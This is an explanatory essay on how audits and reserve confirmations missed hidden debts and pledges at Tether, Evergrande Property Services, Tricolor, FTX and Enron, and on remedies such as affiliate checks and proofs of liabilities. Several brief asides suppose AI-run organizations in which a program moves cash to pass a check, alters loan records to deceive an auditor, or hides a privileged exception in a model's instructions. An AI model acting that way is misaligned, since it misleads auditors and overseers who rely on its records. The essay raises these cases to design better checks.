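A surprise check works only if the organization has no time to move money before the balance is read. Tether and Bitfinex could move hundreds of millions of dollars between accounts at the same bank within a day, and in an AI-run organization a program that manages the cash could do it in seconds. The program might do so without anybody intending to deceive, if its instructions were to keep the balance above the number of tokens whenever somebody asks. The checker should therefore ask for the balance at the close of a day that has already passed.

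Even a check on a surprise date would not reveal a loan that stays in place for months. The blogger Arcieri objected in *The Tether Conundrum Part 2* that the law firm's letter did not cover Tether's liabilities, so the money might have been borrowed. The word "unencumbered" does not rule out an unsecured loan.

Daily balances are better, and the CFTC's count is in effect a very late version of them. They would have shown the jump of 382 million on 15 September 2017 and the drop in November 2018. But they have to come from the bank. Until at least 2018, Tether tracked its reserve mainly in a spreadsheet that staff updated by hand and did not always keep current. It did not even receive all the account statements for the money at Crypto Capital, and kept a ledger of what it believed was there.

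Neither the daily balances nor the surprise dates show whose money is in the account. A full transaction history shows that the 382 million came from Bitfinex on the morning of the review, and that money went back to Bitfinex the day after Deltec's letter. It usually does not show why the money moved. The same transfer could be a loan, a repayment or the return of Tether's own funds, and a checker needs the contracts to tell which. Tether and Bitfinex had at least 51 arrangements under which third parties held or supplied funds, but the CFTC found formal contracts for only 22 of them. The credit agreement of March 2019 described the transfers of the previous November in terms that nobody had finalized when the money moved.

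The best remedy for this case is to check affiliates on the same day. Suppose two companies each owe their customers 100 million but have only 100 million between them. Both can pass if an accountant visits one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, because the money can move between visits. At least one would fail if the accountant checked both on Monday. On 15 September 2017, a simultaneous check of Bitfinex would have found 382 million gone from its account and raised the question of whether it could still pay its own customers. The accountant also has to cancel out what the affiliates owe each other. Otherwise, a promise to pay from a company with no cash can still count as an asset in its affiliate's accounts.

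This works only for affiliates that the checker knows about, and a friendly outsider can also lend the money. In November 2018, the checker would have had to include Crypto Capital, which was not an affiliate.

New York's settlement combined several of these remedies. According to Hunton's *New York Attorney General Announces Settlement with Bitfinex* (2021), for two years the companies had to send the Attorney General quarterly documents on Tether's reserve accounts and on transfers between the two companies, and verify that they kept the reserve apart from operating funds. They also had to publish the reserve's composition and whether it included any loans to affiliates. An unsecured loan from an outsider would still have been hard to spot, because finding one means looking for debts, which is one purpose of an audit.

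### Reserve reports and Tether's audit in late 2026

From 18 January 2027, the US GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, will require stablecoin issuers to hold liquid reserves worth at least as much as their tokens and to disclose details about those reserves. On 21 October 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, became the first federal banking agency to finalize its rule under the Act. The rule takes effect on the same day as the Act, so no issuer has yet had to report under it. Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) describes much of the other agencies' work as still at the proposal stage.

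The OCC's rule requires the reserve to match the tokens "at all times", according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule* (2026). Issuers may hold only the kinds of asset the Act permits, and no more than 40 percent of the reserve may depend on a single counterparty, with some exceptions. The reserve that Tether claimed on 14 September 2017 would have far exceeded this limit, since about 86 percent of it was a claim on Bitfinex.

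The OCC has also drawn up weekly and quarterly reporting forms, which still needed approval from the White House budget office when The Paypers' *OCC finalises GENIUS Act rule for stablecoin issuers* (2026) appeared. Weekly reports would still show reserves only on particular dates, but those dates would be much closer together. Bitfinex held part of Tether's reserve for about fifteen weeks in 2017, so under weekly reporting Tether would have had to disclose the arrangement or repeatedly misreport it to a supervisor with the power to examine and punish the company.

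It is less certain how much of this will apply to Tether. Its main issuing company is in El Salvador, and the Act has a separate registration route for foreign issuers. Some restrictions on foreign stablecoins begin in January 2027, but exchanges and other service providers won't be banned from dealing in noncompliant tokens until July 2028, according to The Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026).

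However, Tether has now completed a full audit. Its first attempt, with Friedman, ended in January 2018, when Tether complained of "excruciatingly detailed procedures" for what it called a relatively simple balance sheet. For years afterwards, it published reports on its reserves at particular dates. CNA's *Stablecoin issuer Tether says KPMG US has audited its 2025 statements* reports that on 13 August 2026 Tether announced that KPMG's American firm had audited the 2025 accounts of its issuing company, Tether International, and that KPMG confirmed to reporters that it had given an unqualified opinion. Tether says that the auditors examined transactions, ownership records and counterparties, and counted every gold bar. It also says that its reserves exceeded its liabilities by 6.8 billion dollars at the end of 2025.

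The full-year audit is far better evidence than a bank letter because it covers debts and the movement of cash as well as the closing balance. It does not settle what happened in 2017 and 2018. Tether did not release the audited statements when it announced the result, so outsiders have to take the details on trust. An audited year-end figure also goes out of date quickly. finews' *KPMG Counted Every Gold Bar* (2026) notes that the surplus Tether reported for its whole group fell from 8.23 billion dollars to 4.11 billion in the three months to the end of June 2026.

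## Evergrande Property Services, Tricolor and assets that existed but were pledged

Tether's money moved in and out of its account, so more frequent checks would have exposed the gaps. Frequent checks do not help if the money stays in the account while somebody else gains the right to take it. This happened to Evergrande Property Services, a property manager listed in Hong Kong. In March 2022, while reviewing its 2021 accounts, the company found that banks had taken about 13.4 billion yuan (2 billion dollars) of its deposits, according to its *Preliminary Findings of the Independent Investigation*. Its subsidiaries had pledged the deposits as security for loans to other companies. The loss exceeded the company's 2021 revenue, which its *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2021* (2023) put at 13.2 billion yuan.

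China Evergrande, a heavily indebted property developer, was the controlling shareholder, and the borrowed money went to its group. The services company's other shareholders bore part of the loss without having agreed to any of it.

### How the deposits came to back other companies' loans

In February 2023, Evergrande Property Services published the findings of a committee of its independent directors in *Key Findings of the Independent Investigation*. People the committee interviewed said the developer's group had proposed a "special financing project" in mid-to-late December 2020. A subsidiary of the services company would pledge a deposit to a bank, and an outside company would borrow against it and pass the money to the developer's group, often through several other companies. Between 28 December 2020 and 2 August 2021, six subsidiaries pledged deposits to eight banks for 36 outside companies,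 and the money passed through as many as 46 intermediaries.

In the first pledge, the subsidiary Jinbi Property pledged a 2 billion yuan deposit, and an outside company obtained acceptance drafts for that amount. (An acceptance draft is a bank's promise to pay on a later date, which the holder can usually sell for cash at once.) About 1.98 billion yuan reached a subsidiary of the developer. In March 2021 companies in the developer's group sent the same sum back, the outside company repaid the bank, and the pledge ended. Within days Jinbi Property pledged another 2 billion yuan to a second bank for a second borrower. That borrower defaulted, and the bank took the deposit in September.

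In June 2021 the developer's group borrowed 2.7 billion yuan from an outside company and used it to repay that much of its debt to the services company. Two subsidiaries of the services company then pledged 2.7 billion yuan of deposits so that six outside companies, including the original lender, could raise funds from a bank. Those funds went back to the original lender. The developer had repaid the debt on paper, but in effect the services company had exchanged it for a deposit that it would lose if the six companies defaulted. They had defaulted by late September.

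The largest set of pledges began in January 2021, when four subsidiaries pledged 8 billion yuan of deposits to secure bank loans to 16 outside companies. Those pledges came due in July. Jinbi Property then lent 8.7 billion yuan to a joint venture in which the developer's group held 49 percent. The joint venture sent 8 billion to outside companies, including some of the 16 borrowers. The borrowers repaid the banks, and the services company's subsidiaries pledged 8.7 billion of deposits to four other banks for a new group of borrowers. By 30 July the joint venture had repaid Jinbi Property. The dates and amounts suggest that the services company's own cash freed the first set of deposits, and that the new pledges raised the money to pay it back. A balance check on 30 June or 31 July would not have shown the loan.

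The developer's staff proposed, approved and handled all the pledges. The committee found no sign that anyone at the services company had signed the approval forms, though several of its executive directors had approved opening the accounts and putting money in them. The developer's group also controlled the subsidiaries' official seals, which work much like signatures on Chinese contracts. The subsidiaries did not investigate the borrowers or demand security in return, and the committee concluded that none of the pledges met a business need of the services company.

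China Evergrande's chief executive and finance head resigned in July 2022 after the preliminary findings implicated them, according to Reuters' *China Evergrande CEO, CFO step down after probe into property services unit* (2022). The South China Morning Post reported that the developer's own inquiry found that "no apparent queries or challenges were raised" when the transactions took place.

The services company had, in a sense, separated its duties. Its directors approved the deposits, which looked harmless, while somebody else approved the pledges that put them at risk. A group of companies run by AI could easily repeat this if one system held the signing credentials for every subsidiary.

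### A full balance and the question to ask

The banks financed the outside companies with the services company's deposits as security. The pledges did not reduce the deposits, which stayed in place until the borrowers defaulted. The committee reported how much was under pledge on four dates.

| Date | Deposits under pledge | What a balance check could find |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2020 | 2 billion yuan | The 2 billion, in full |
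| 30 June 2021 | At least 10 billion | The 10 billion, in full |
| 2 August 2021 | 13.4 billion | The 13.4 billion, in full |
| 31 December 2021 | None | 13.4 billion gone |

The first two dates are the closing dates of the 2020 annual accounts and the 2021 half-year accounts. The June figure could be as high as 12.7 billion, depending on when the subsidiaries signed the 2.7 billion pledge. In August 2022 Hong Kong's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, opened an enquiry into both sets of accounts and an investigation of PwC's audit of the 2020 accounts (FRC, 2022). The investigation is not a finding that PwC did anything wrong.

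If an auditor had asked the bank at the end of 2020 how much the subsidiary had on deposit, the bank could have truthfully confirmed 2 billion, though none of it was free for the subsidiary to use. To learn about the pledge, the auditor would have needed to ask whether anyone, including the bank, had the right to take or hold back any of the deposit to cover the debts of the subsidiary or anyone else.

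The Australian guidance on bank confirmations suggests asking what a bank holds as security for the client's debts to that bank, but here the debtors were outside companies. A bank employee who read the question literally could have answered "nothing". The guidance also suggests asking about guarantees, so an auditor who used the whole list would have had a second chance to find the pledges. Asking about the whole year would also have been sensible, because some pledges ended in March and July and others replaced them almost immediately.

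The bank was a party to the pledge, so it almost certainly knew about it and was the best-informed source a checker could ask. When the borrowers defaulted, the banks deducted or transferred the deposits themselves, so in most cases the same bank probably held both the money and the pledge.

We do not know whether PwC asked the banks about the pledges, because Evergrande Property Services did not include their correspondence in its published findings. We also cannot be sure that the banks would have answered honestly. Some of the borrowers told the committee that they had no business contact with the services company's subsidiaries and that the banks had approached them to arrange the transactions. The committee could not interview the banks to test this. If it is true, the bank staff who knew most about the pledges had helped set them up, and the auditor would have wanted an answer from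 another department.

An ordinary balance check at the end of 2021 would have shown that the money was gone, but the banks had already taken it. They took 4.7 billion yuan in the second half of September and the other 8.7 billion between 22 October and 9 December. If the banks had sent monthly statements directly to the independent directors, the directors could have seen the first losses almost six months before the company announced them. The directors probably couldn't have saved the remaining 8.7 billion, which the subsidiaries had already pledged, but they could have warned the shareholders.

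### Trying to recover 13.4 billion yuan

Evergrande Property Services could seek compensation from the borrowers whose debts its deposits had paid, or from whoever had ended up with the money. In February 2023 it was mainly discussing a settlement with China Evergrande, whose group would transfer assets to the services company to cancel the debt. The two sides had not finalized the terms.

The services company had held cash in a bank, and now it had claims on a group that was short of money and an offer of assets that still needed valuing. A claim on the banks might have been better, since they could presumably pay, but it would have required showing that the pledge contracts were invalid. The committee could not get enough information about the banks' dealings with the borrowers to analyze that question. Trading in the company's shares had been suspended since 21 March 2022 and had not resumed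 when the company published the findings.

### Tricolor's car loans

A single bank can usually say what has happened to a deposit. A car loan is harder to track because the borrower's promise to pay is a contract in a file and a row in a database, and two lenders can each believe they have first claim on it. Prosecutors say Tricolor Holdings, an American used-car dealer, borrowed against the same loans more than once in this way.

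Tricolor sold cars on credit, mostly to people with poor credit ratings or none, and borrowed against what its customers owed it. It had more than 60 dealerships, largely in Texas and California. Octus' *Tricolor Implosion Creates First-of-Its-Kind Auto Loan Securitization Litigation With Industrywide Implications* (2026) describes how the borrowing worked. Tricolor first sold new loans to separate companies it had set up, and banks financed the purchases through temporary credit lines known as warehouse lines. Once enough loans had accumulated, Tricolor moved them into another company, which issued bonds backed by the loans. The money from bond investors repaid the bank, and the credit line could then fund new loans. Each loan therefore had to come off the warehouse lender's list of collateral when it joined the pool backing the bonds.

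In December 2025 prosecutors charged Tricolor's founder and chief executive, Daniel Chu, and its chief operating officer, David Goodgame, with defrauding lenders. They allege that by August 2025 Tricolor had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only about $1.4 billion of real collateral (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto*, 2025). On those figures, about 36 percent of the pledged collateral did not exist or did not qualify.

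Double pledging accounts for only part of the alleged gap of 800 million. According to Cadwalader's *Money For Nothing* (2026), a law firm's account of the indictment, Tricolor also edited its data to make overdue loans look current and put forward loans it had already written off. For at least one credit line, it allegedly left cars on the list of collateral after selling them. A lender could in principle detect these practices by checking one loan or one car at a time. A loan pledged twice is harder to detect because the customer, the car and the payments can all be genuine.

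The SEC's *Daniel Chu; Jerome Kollar; Ameryn Seibold* (2026) describes a civil suit that makes similar allegations on behalf of the bond investors. The suit alleges that Tricolor told them nobody else had a claim on the loans behind their bonds, though its executives knew it had pledged many of those loans elsewhere or would soon do so.

### One hundred loans and two lenders

A hypothetical dealer is owed $1 million on 100 car loans of $10,000 each. Lender A advances $800,000 and takes a pledge over all 100 loans. The dealer then renumbers the loans and offers them to Lender B, which also advances $800,000.

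Each lender picks ten loans at random, reads the contracts, looks at the payment records and phones the customers. Every loan they pick is real and up to date. Each lender concludes that it has 1 million of good loans behind its advance of 800,000, and would conclude the same if it checked all 100.

Yet the two lenders have lent a total of 1.6 million against loans worth 1 million. If the dealer fails and the lenders split the proceeds equally, each receives 500,000, or 62.5 cents on the dollar, even if every customer pays in full.

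The lenders could discover the problem by comparing their lists, which would show 200 pledged loans but only 100 cars. Even comparing the two samples of ten would give them about a 67 percent chance of finding at least one loan in both. With 10,000 loans and samples of 1,000, they could expect about 100 matches. They would have to compare something the dealer cannot easily change, such as the car's identification number, because the new loan numbers would make the two lists look unrelated. Charltons Quantum's *Former Tricolor Executives Charged over Alleged US.9 Billion ABS Fraud* (2026) notes that the SEC accuses Tricolor's executives of altering loan identifiers, among other data.

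A custodian can also stop a second loan against the same contract without seeing the first lender's list. A paper contract should have only one signed original, so if the first lender's custodian has it, the second lender's custodian cannot truthfully confirm having it too. To get past this check, the dealer must forge an original or find a custodian who accepts copies or does not inspect the documents.

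### What the custodian and the servicers saw

Wilmington Trust was the custodian for Tricolor's bonds. Holders of about $270 million of the riskier bonds sued it in January 2026. According to Octus, they claim that Wilmington Trust had to check each file for a signed original of the loan and the car's certificate of title, or evidence of an electronic title filing, and that it failed to do so for at least seven years. When Octus published its report, Wilmington Trust was not yet required to answer the complaint, and the parties were still arguing over which court should hear the case.

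If the allegation is true, the custodian had a very good chance to expose the double pledging and missed it. If Wilmington Trust found an original in every file, somebody may have forged documents, or the missing originals may have belonged to the warehouse lenders' collateral. Wilmington Trust also had roles in the warehouse and loan facilities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tricolor Asset-Backed Security Trustee Wilmington Trust Resigns* (2025), but it is unclear whether those roles included keeping loan files. If they did, it could have compared the files from both sides.

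A servicer collects customers' payments and reports on them to the lenders. Tricolor did this itself until it collapsed, so the company that owed the lenders money also told them how their collateral was performing. Vervent, an outside firm, was the backup servicer, but it says it had no part in making or servicing the loans before the bankruptcy. In September 2025 a court authorized Vervent to take over servicing most of Tricolor's loans. Tricolor had reportedly made about 100,000 loans, but Vervent's chief executive, David Johnson, said in GlobalCapital's *Servicer view of 'largest Chapter 7 bankruptcy in history'* (2026) that Vervent found only about 70,000.

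Johnson also said that checkers testing the documents behind securitizations had sampled as few as 10 percent of them, and that the figure rose to about 100 percent after Tricolor failed. Small samples alone do not seem to explain why nobody noticed. If 30 percent of the loans in a pool had no original document, a checker who looked for originals in ten random files would find at least one missing 97 percent of the time. It seems more likely that checkers were not looking for originals, that Tricolor had prepared the files they saw, or that the loans without originals were concentrated in pools that few people examined.

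Customers' payments could also have provided a clue. Each instalment can go to only one lender, so a dealer that has pledged the loan twice must find the same amount elsewhere to pay the second. In a separate suit against Barclays, JPMorgan Chase and Fifth Third Bank, the bondholders said that audits in 2022 and 2024 had found nearly half of the payments on customers' loans posted to the wrong lender's bank account. Double pledging could cause this, but so could very bad bookkeeping. The banks called the findings tangential discrepancies and said that they too had lost money to Tricolor. A judge dismissed the suit in June 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in The Western Journal's *Former Tricolor CEO Pleads Not Guilty to Alleged $800 Million Plot* (2026).

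Prosecutors say that during audits Tricolor entered fake customer payments and changed the field that recorded which lender had a claim on each loan, so a visiting auditor might not have seen its ordinary records. In a secretly recorded call in August 2025, Chu allegedly worried that a lender might send an auditor who would say "pull this up on your screen". An AI system that manages a company's borrowing could alter such a field across every loan within seconds, either to deceive an auditor or because it had been told to clear up inconsistencies. Lenders therefore need a record of their claims that the borrower cannot edit.

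According to the bondholders, a junior analyst at one of the warehouse lenders uncovered the fraud that August. Cadwalader reports that lenders had noticed loans that Tricolor described as up to date even though their balances were not falling. This discrepancy would have exposed the loans with altered payment data, but not necessarily a healthy loan that Tricolor had pledged twice.

### Three guilty pleas and a trial in January

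Tricolor filed for bankruptcy on 10 September 2025. Jerome Kollar, its chief financial officer, and Ameryn Seibold, a finance executive, pleaded guilty to fraud that December. In June 2026 prosecutors obtained a new indictment with eight counts against Chu (National Law Review, *DOJ Revives Rare 'Financial Kingpin' Statute in Expanded Prosecution of Tricolor Founder*, 2026), and Goodgame also pleaded guilty. Kollar, Seibold and Goodgame are cooperating with prosecutors. Chu has pleaded not guilty.

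In August the judge refused to dismiss the lead count, which accuses Chu of running a continuing financial crimes enterprise. Chu then tried to exclude everything investigators had taken from his devices and online accounts. On 20 November the judge suppressed some message threads because agents had collected far more than the warrants allowed, but he found no bad faith and did not suppress the rest of the evidence, according to Steptoe's *When a Responsive Text Does Not Make the Entire Thread Responsive* (2026). The trial is due to start on 25 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Investigators Face Scrutiny Over Electronic Evidence Search in Tricolor Criminal Case*.

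The three guilty pleas do not prove the case against Chu. The evidence that collateral was missing is stronger than the evidence for any particular account of who ordered the fraud. A forensic firm hired by the bankruptcy trustee concluded that Tricolor may have overstated the collateral available for borrowing by at least 675 million dollars. The gap between the 100,000 loans reported and the 70,000 that Vervent found also suggests that collateral was missing, but a count of loans cannot confirm the dollar figure.

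### One bank's answer or many lenders' lists

The banks that took Evergrande Property Services' deposits knew about the pledges, so an auditor could have learned of them by asking each bank about its own dealings. This question is easy to add to a confirmation request. Under the American standard, auditors decide whether to ask it, but asking every time would be safer, at least when a controlling shareholder needs money.

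That question would not have been enough at Tricolor. A warehouse lender and the bonds' custodian could each truthfully reply that it had a first claim on a loan and knew of no other. To find the second claim, somebody had to compare the answers or insist on seeing the only original. Lenders may be reluctant to show their lists to competitors, but they could send the vehicle identification numbers to a shared registry that rejects any number already pledged to someone else.

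Such a registry would suit an AI-run lender, since software can easily compare a few hundred thousand numbers. But it would depend on every lender reporting to it, because a dealer that wanted to pledge the same loans twice would look for a lender that didn't.

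## FTX and the debts and privileges a statement of assets leaves out

Evergrande's banks and Tricolor's lenders each knew of at least one claim on the assets they dealt with. At FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, the largest claims belonged to its customers, and FTX itself kept the list of those claims in its database. The same database recorded about $8 billion owed by Alameda Research, an affiliated trading firm, under labels that did not mention Alameda.

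Sam Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX and Alameda. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and he received 25 years in prison. The appeals court upheld the conviction in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Judge Parker, 2026), which summarizes the testimony of three of his former deputies: Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, and Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, who built FTX's software. All three had pleaded guilty. Two regulators' complaints from December 2022 describe the bookkeeping in more detail. These are allegations, but the trial evidence supported their main points.

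### How customers' dollars reached Alameda

FTX opened in May 2019 without bank accounts for its customers' money. According to the CFTC's *Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), customers who wanted to deposit dollars had to wire them to accounts that Alameda owned. Alameda's staff then credited the customer by hand on FTX's ledger. Some of the accounts were in the name of a subsidiary, North Dimension, whose website disclosed no connection to Alameda, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2022).

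A customer who wired $10,000 would see a $10,000 balance on FTX. That balance correctly recorded what FTX owed, but the dollars usually stayed in Alameda's account, mixed with Alameda's own money, and Alameda used them for its trading and investments. By about August 2020 FTX had its own accounts for customers' dollars, but nobody moved the earlier deposits into them, and some customers kept sending deposits to Alameda.

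FTX's ledger recorded these deposits in an internal account called "fiat@ftx.com" (fiat money is government-issued currency). In 2022 staff tried to separate out Alameda's share. It was more than $8 billion, which exceeded all the revenue FTX had ever earned. They moved it to another account, where FTX's software automatically charged Alameda interest. The SEC alleges that Bankman-Fried then had them move it to an account that would not be charged. He later called this last account "our Korean friend's account". According to Forkast, Wang testified that it was an Alameda sub-account with a balance of minus $8 billion.

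Alameda's lenders could not identify the debt either. Alameda combined it with what it had borrowed from outside firms and called it all loans in the quarterly balance sheets it sent them.

Bankman-Fried blamed carelessness. He told a journalist after the collapse that people had wired $8 billion to Alameda and "we basically forgot about the stub account". At his trial he said that he had been surprised to learn of the balance in October 2022, and that his biggest mistake was not having a risk-management team. But Singh testified that Bankman-Fried was not surprised to learn that Alameda was borrowing $13 billion from FTX, and the jury rejected Bankman-Fried's defence.

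His story was probably false, but something like it could easily happen in an AI-run exchange. A program might open a temporary account to get around a missing bank connection, and later programs might never be assigned to clear it. A good check should find the debt whether it was hidden or forgotten.

### An account that could go below zero

Alameda also took money from FTX through its trading account. FTX's software normally checked that customers could pay for their orders and sold off their positions if their collateral fell too low. From about August 2019, on Bankman-Fried's instructions, FTX's programmers let the balance of Alameda's account fall below zero. Alameda could then withdraw coins it did not have, which came from other customers' deposits. In about May 2020, FTX also exempted Alameda from the automatic sales.

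The limit on how far Alameda could go below zero began at $1 billion and eventually reached $65 billion. Wang testified that they had chosen a number "so high it would never be hit". Blockworks' *Alameda was spending more trading than FTX was making in revenue* reports his account that perhaps a dozen other customers had credit lines above $1 million, and none had one in the billions. He also said that in 2020, when FTX's revenue was around $150 million, he had found Alameda about $200 million below zero. A filing in FTX's bankruptcy called the arrangement a "$65 billion backdoor", according to CryptoSlate's *Alameda had $65B artificial credit line, 43,000% more than FTX market makers*.

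The credit line mattered most in the spring of 2022, when cryptocurrency prices fell and lenders asked Alameda for their money back. Alameda repaid them by drawing billions more from FTX. FTX gave investors audited accounts that did not mention the credit line, and Bankman-Fried told the press that no party had privileged access.

### Seven billion dollars, honestly confirmed

Suppose an exchange owes its customers $20 billion. It has let an affiliate take $13 billion, the figure Singh gave for Alameda's borrowing, and holds the other $7 billion in bank accounts and digital wallets. (The $20 billion and $7 billion are invented.) The banks confirm their balances, and the exchange proves that it controls the wallets. Its statement of $7 billion in assets is true, but a reader cannot tell from it whether that is enough to repay customers.

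The exchange could make things worse by adding up its debts from its own ledger. The affiliate is also a customer, with a balance of minus 13 billion, so the sum of all customer balances is

- 20 billion − 13 billion = 7 billion

The exchange can now accurately announce that it holds $7 billion against net customer balances of $7 billion. But unless the affiliate repays, the exchange's customers can get back only 35 cents on the dollar.

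Confirmations from Alameda's side would have left a similar gap. North Dimension's bank could have confirmed the dollars in the company's account, but the record of which FTX customers were owed that money was in FTX's database. A complete list of Alameda's digital coins would have included a very large holding of FTT, a token that FTX had issued. Alameda valued its FTT at the market price, although selling that much would have driven the price down sharply.

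Bankman-Fried testified that he had thought Alameda's assets exceeded its debts, including what it owed FTX, by about $10 billion. White notes in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* that one of the group's investments, a stake in the AI company Anthropic, substantially helped fund repayments to customers. The appeals court still held that FTX had defrauded its customers as soon as their money went to Alameda, however strongly Bankman-Fried believed he could return it. FTX's terms of service had promised that customers' digital assets would not be lent to FTX. Even a perfect comparison of total assets with total debts could not have shown whether FTX was keeping that promise.

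### A tree that adds up the debts

A proof of liabilities attempts to supply the missing number, which is the total an exchange owes its customers. The exchange publishes a commitment to that total, and each customer can check that it includes their own balance. These checks come from outside the exchange, but each covers only one entry, and no bank can confirm the whole list.

*Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) describes an early design by Maxwell and Todd that uses a hash tree. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and nobody has a practical way to find two different sets of data with the same fingerprint. A hash tree combines fingerprints in pairs until only one is left, and Maxwell and Todd's version also carries the balances up the tree.

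Suppose an exchange has four customers. It owes Ana 30, Ben 20, Chloe 60 and Dan 15.

1. The exchange makes a leaf for each customer, containing the balance and a fingerprint of the customer's details and balance.
2. It joins Ana's and Ben's leaves into a node with the sum 50, and Chloe's and Dan's into a node with the sum 75. Each node also gets a fingerprint, which the exchange computes from the sums and fingerprints of the two items below it.
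3. It joins these two nodes in the same way into the root, which has the sum 125, and publishes the root.

To check her balance, Ana needs only Ben's leaf and the node above Chloe and Dan, which join her branch on the way up to the root. She rebuilds her leaf from her balance of 30, adds Ben's 20 to get 50, then adds 75 from the other node to get 125, computing the fingerprints as she goes. If her result matches the published root, the total includes her 30. An exchange with a million customers would need a tree of about 20 levels, so each customer would do about 20 such additions.

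Suppose the exchange enters Chloe's balance as 0 to make its debts look smaller. The total at the root falls to 65. Ana, Ben and Dan can still follow their branches to the root, but Chloe cannot, because no valid branch leads from a balance of 60 to the published root. The exchange could show her a different root, but she could detect this by comparing it with Ana's.

Such a tree needs a rule against negative balances. If the exchange in the earlier example gave its affiliate a leaf of minus $13 billion, the tree would correctly add up to $7 billion and honest customers would find their own balances in it. In Maxwell and Todd's version, a customer might spot a negative number along their branch, but only because the design reveals other people's balances, as it revealed Ben's to Ana. Some later designs hide the amounts and use a separate cryptographic proof that each one lies within an allowed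 range.

*LPOR* (2026) proposes publishing the full list of customer balances, with a code in place of each name and no negative amounts, so that anyone can add it up. An exchange in FTX's position would have had to publish the $20 billion or leave some customers out. Those customers would still have to notice that their balances were missing.

Several large exchanges already publish proofs of this kind. Binance uses a compact proof that its customers' balances add up to the stated total, which an auditor can verify without seeing the balances. Customers still have to check that their own balances are right.

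### The chance that somebody notices

Suppose an exchange leaves out *k* balances, and each of their owners checks independently with probability *p*. The chance that one particular owner does not check is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of them checks is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. So

- chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 1 percent of owners check and the exchange omits 300 balances, the chance that at least one owner of an omitted balance checks is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The proof can therefore work even if few owners check, but the exchange decides which balances to omit and can choose them to lower that chance. In each row of the table, the exchange hides $300 million of debt.

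| Balances the exchange omits | Chance that each owner checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ordinary accounts of $1 million | 1 percent | 95 percent |
| 3 accounts of $100 million | 1 percent | 3 percent |
| 300 dormant accounts of $1 million | 0.01 percent | 3 percent |
| 3 accounts whose owners have agreed not to check | 0 | 0 |

The second row may be too pessimistic, since a customer with $100 million at an exchange has more reason to check than most. The third row seems more realistic, because an exchange knows who has not logged in for two years and could predict fairly well who will not check.

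Mohamed and Karame make this objection to earlier work, which argued that a system could be secure if as few as 0.05 percent of customers checked. At that rate, an exchange would have to omit about 6,000 balances before the formula gave a 95 percent chance of detection, even if the checks were independent and random.

They are more worried about the last row. In their example, an insolvent exchange asks a customer, Alice, to let it record her balance as 0 in the next proof. In return, it promises to pay her before other customers, perhaps with something extra. A selfish Alice would always accept because she risks nothing. She can still run the check later, complain that the exchange left her out, and appear to be a victim.

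One proposed remedy is to make customers sign every change to their balances and have auditors check that the signatures are there. The exchange could then record a balance of 0 for Alice only if she signed a withdrawal, and after that she could no longer show that it owed her anything. Alice could still sign in return for a private promise, but she would have to trust an exchange that she knows is hiding its debts.

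### Debts and terms with no leaf

Even if every customer checked, the total would include only what the exchange owes customers. A bank that has lent the exchange $2 billion has no leaf in the tree, and neither does someone suing it for $500 million, though both might compete with customers for the same assets if the exchange failed. An exchange could add its lenders, and each lender could then check its own branch. A lawsuit is harder to add because nobody knows what the exchange will owe until a court decides or the parties settle.

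A proof of liabilities also omits private terms, because each leaf records only a balance. If Alameda had borrowed nothing and FTX had held every coin it owed, a proof of reserves and a proof of liabilities could both have been correct one evening, and Alameda could still have started drawing on its $65 billion credit line the next morning.

Somebody has to look at the software to find a privilege like this. Citation Needed's *The FTX trial, day four* describes prosecutors showing the jury screenshots of FTX's code while Wang explained what it did. The descriptive names in the code made this fairly easy to follow. An outside reviewer with access to the code could have searched it years earlier for rules that applied to only one customer, and the ledger for any account far below zero. In an AI-run organization, such an exception might be in a model's instructions instead of the code, so a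 reviewer should ask for both.

### Enron's barges

A side agreement is harder to find if nobody writes it down. One of the best-known disputed deals at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, depended on what people had said in a phone call. The executive who took over FTX for its bankruptcy had earlier dealt with Enron's aftermath.

In late December 1999 Enron sold the investment bank Merrill Lynch an interest in power-generating barges off the coast of Nigeria for $28 million. Merrill paid $7 million in cash and borrowed the rest from an Enron affiliate. The SEC alleged in a March 2003 complaint that the deal allowed Enron to report $28 million of revenue and $12 million of pre-tax profit just before the end of the year. It also alleged that Enron had orally promised to get Merrill out of the deal within six months at an agreed profit.

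In June 2000 a partnership called LJM2 bought Merrill's interest for $7.525 million. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran LJM2. Merrill had also received a fee of $250,000, so its gain was

- 7.525 million + 0.25 million − 7 million = 0.775 million

This is a return of about 11 percent on Merrill's cash in roughly six months. If Enron had guaranteed that Merrill would get out at a profit, Merrill was not taking an owner's risk. In that case, it had in substance lent Enron $7 million at a high rate of interest, and Enron should have recorded a debt and no profit.

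Enron's bank could not have told a sale from a loan, because the same $7 million would have arrived either way. The written contract described a sale. The defendants in the later criminal case said Fastow had promised only to try to find another buyer, which would have left Merrill with the risk that nobody wanted the barges.

Merrill paid $80 million to settle the SEC's claims over this deal and another with Enron, without admitting or denying them. In 2004 a jury convicted four former Merrill bankers and a former Enron finance executive. Two years later, in *United States v. Brown*, a federal appeals court reversed all four bankers' conspiracy and fraud convictions, mainly because the prosecutors' theory of fraud did not fit employees who believed they were doing what Enron wanted. The court upheld banker James Brown's conviction for perjury and obstruction over his grand jury testimony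 about the alleged promise. The reversals therefore do not mean that Enron made no promise.

### Asking the other side to sign

An auditor who suspects a side agreement can ask the counterparty to confirm that none exists. In its standards, the PCAOB tells auditors to presume a risk of fraud in how a company records revenue, and suggests asking customers to confirm the terms of their contracts and the absence of side agreements.

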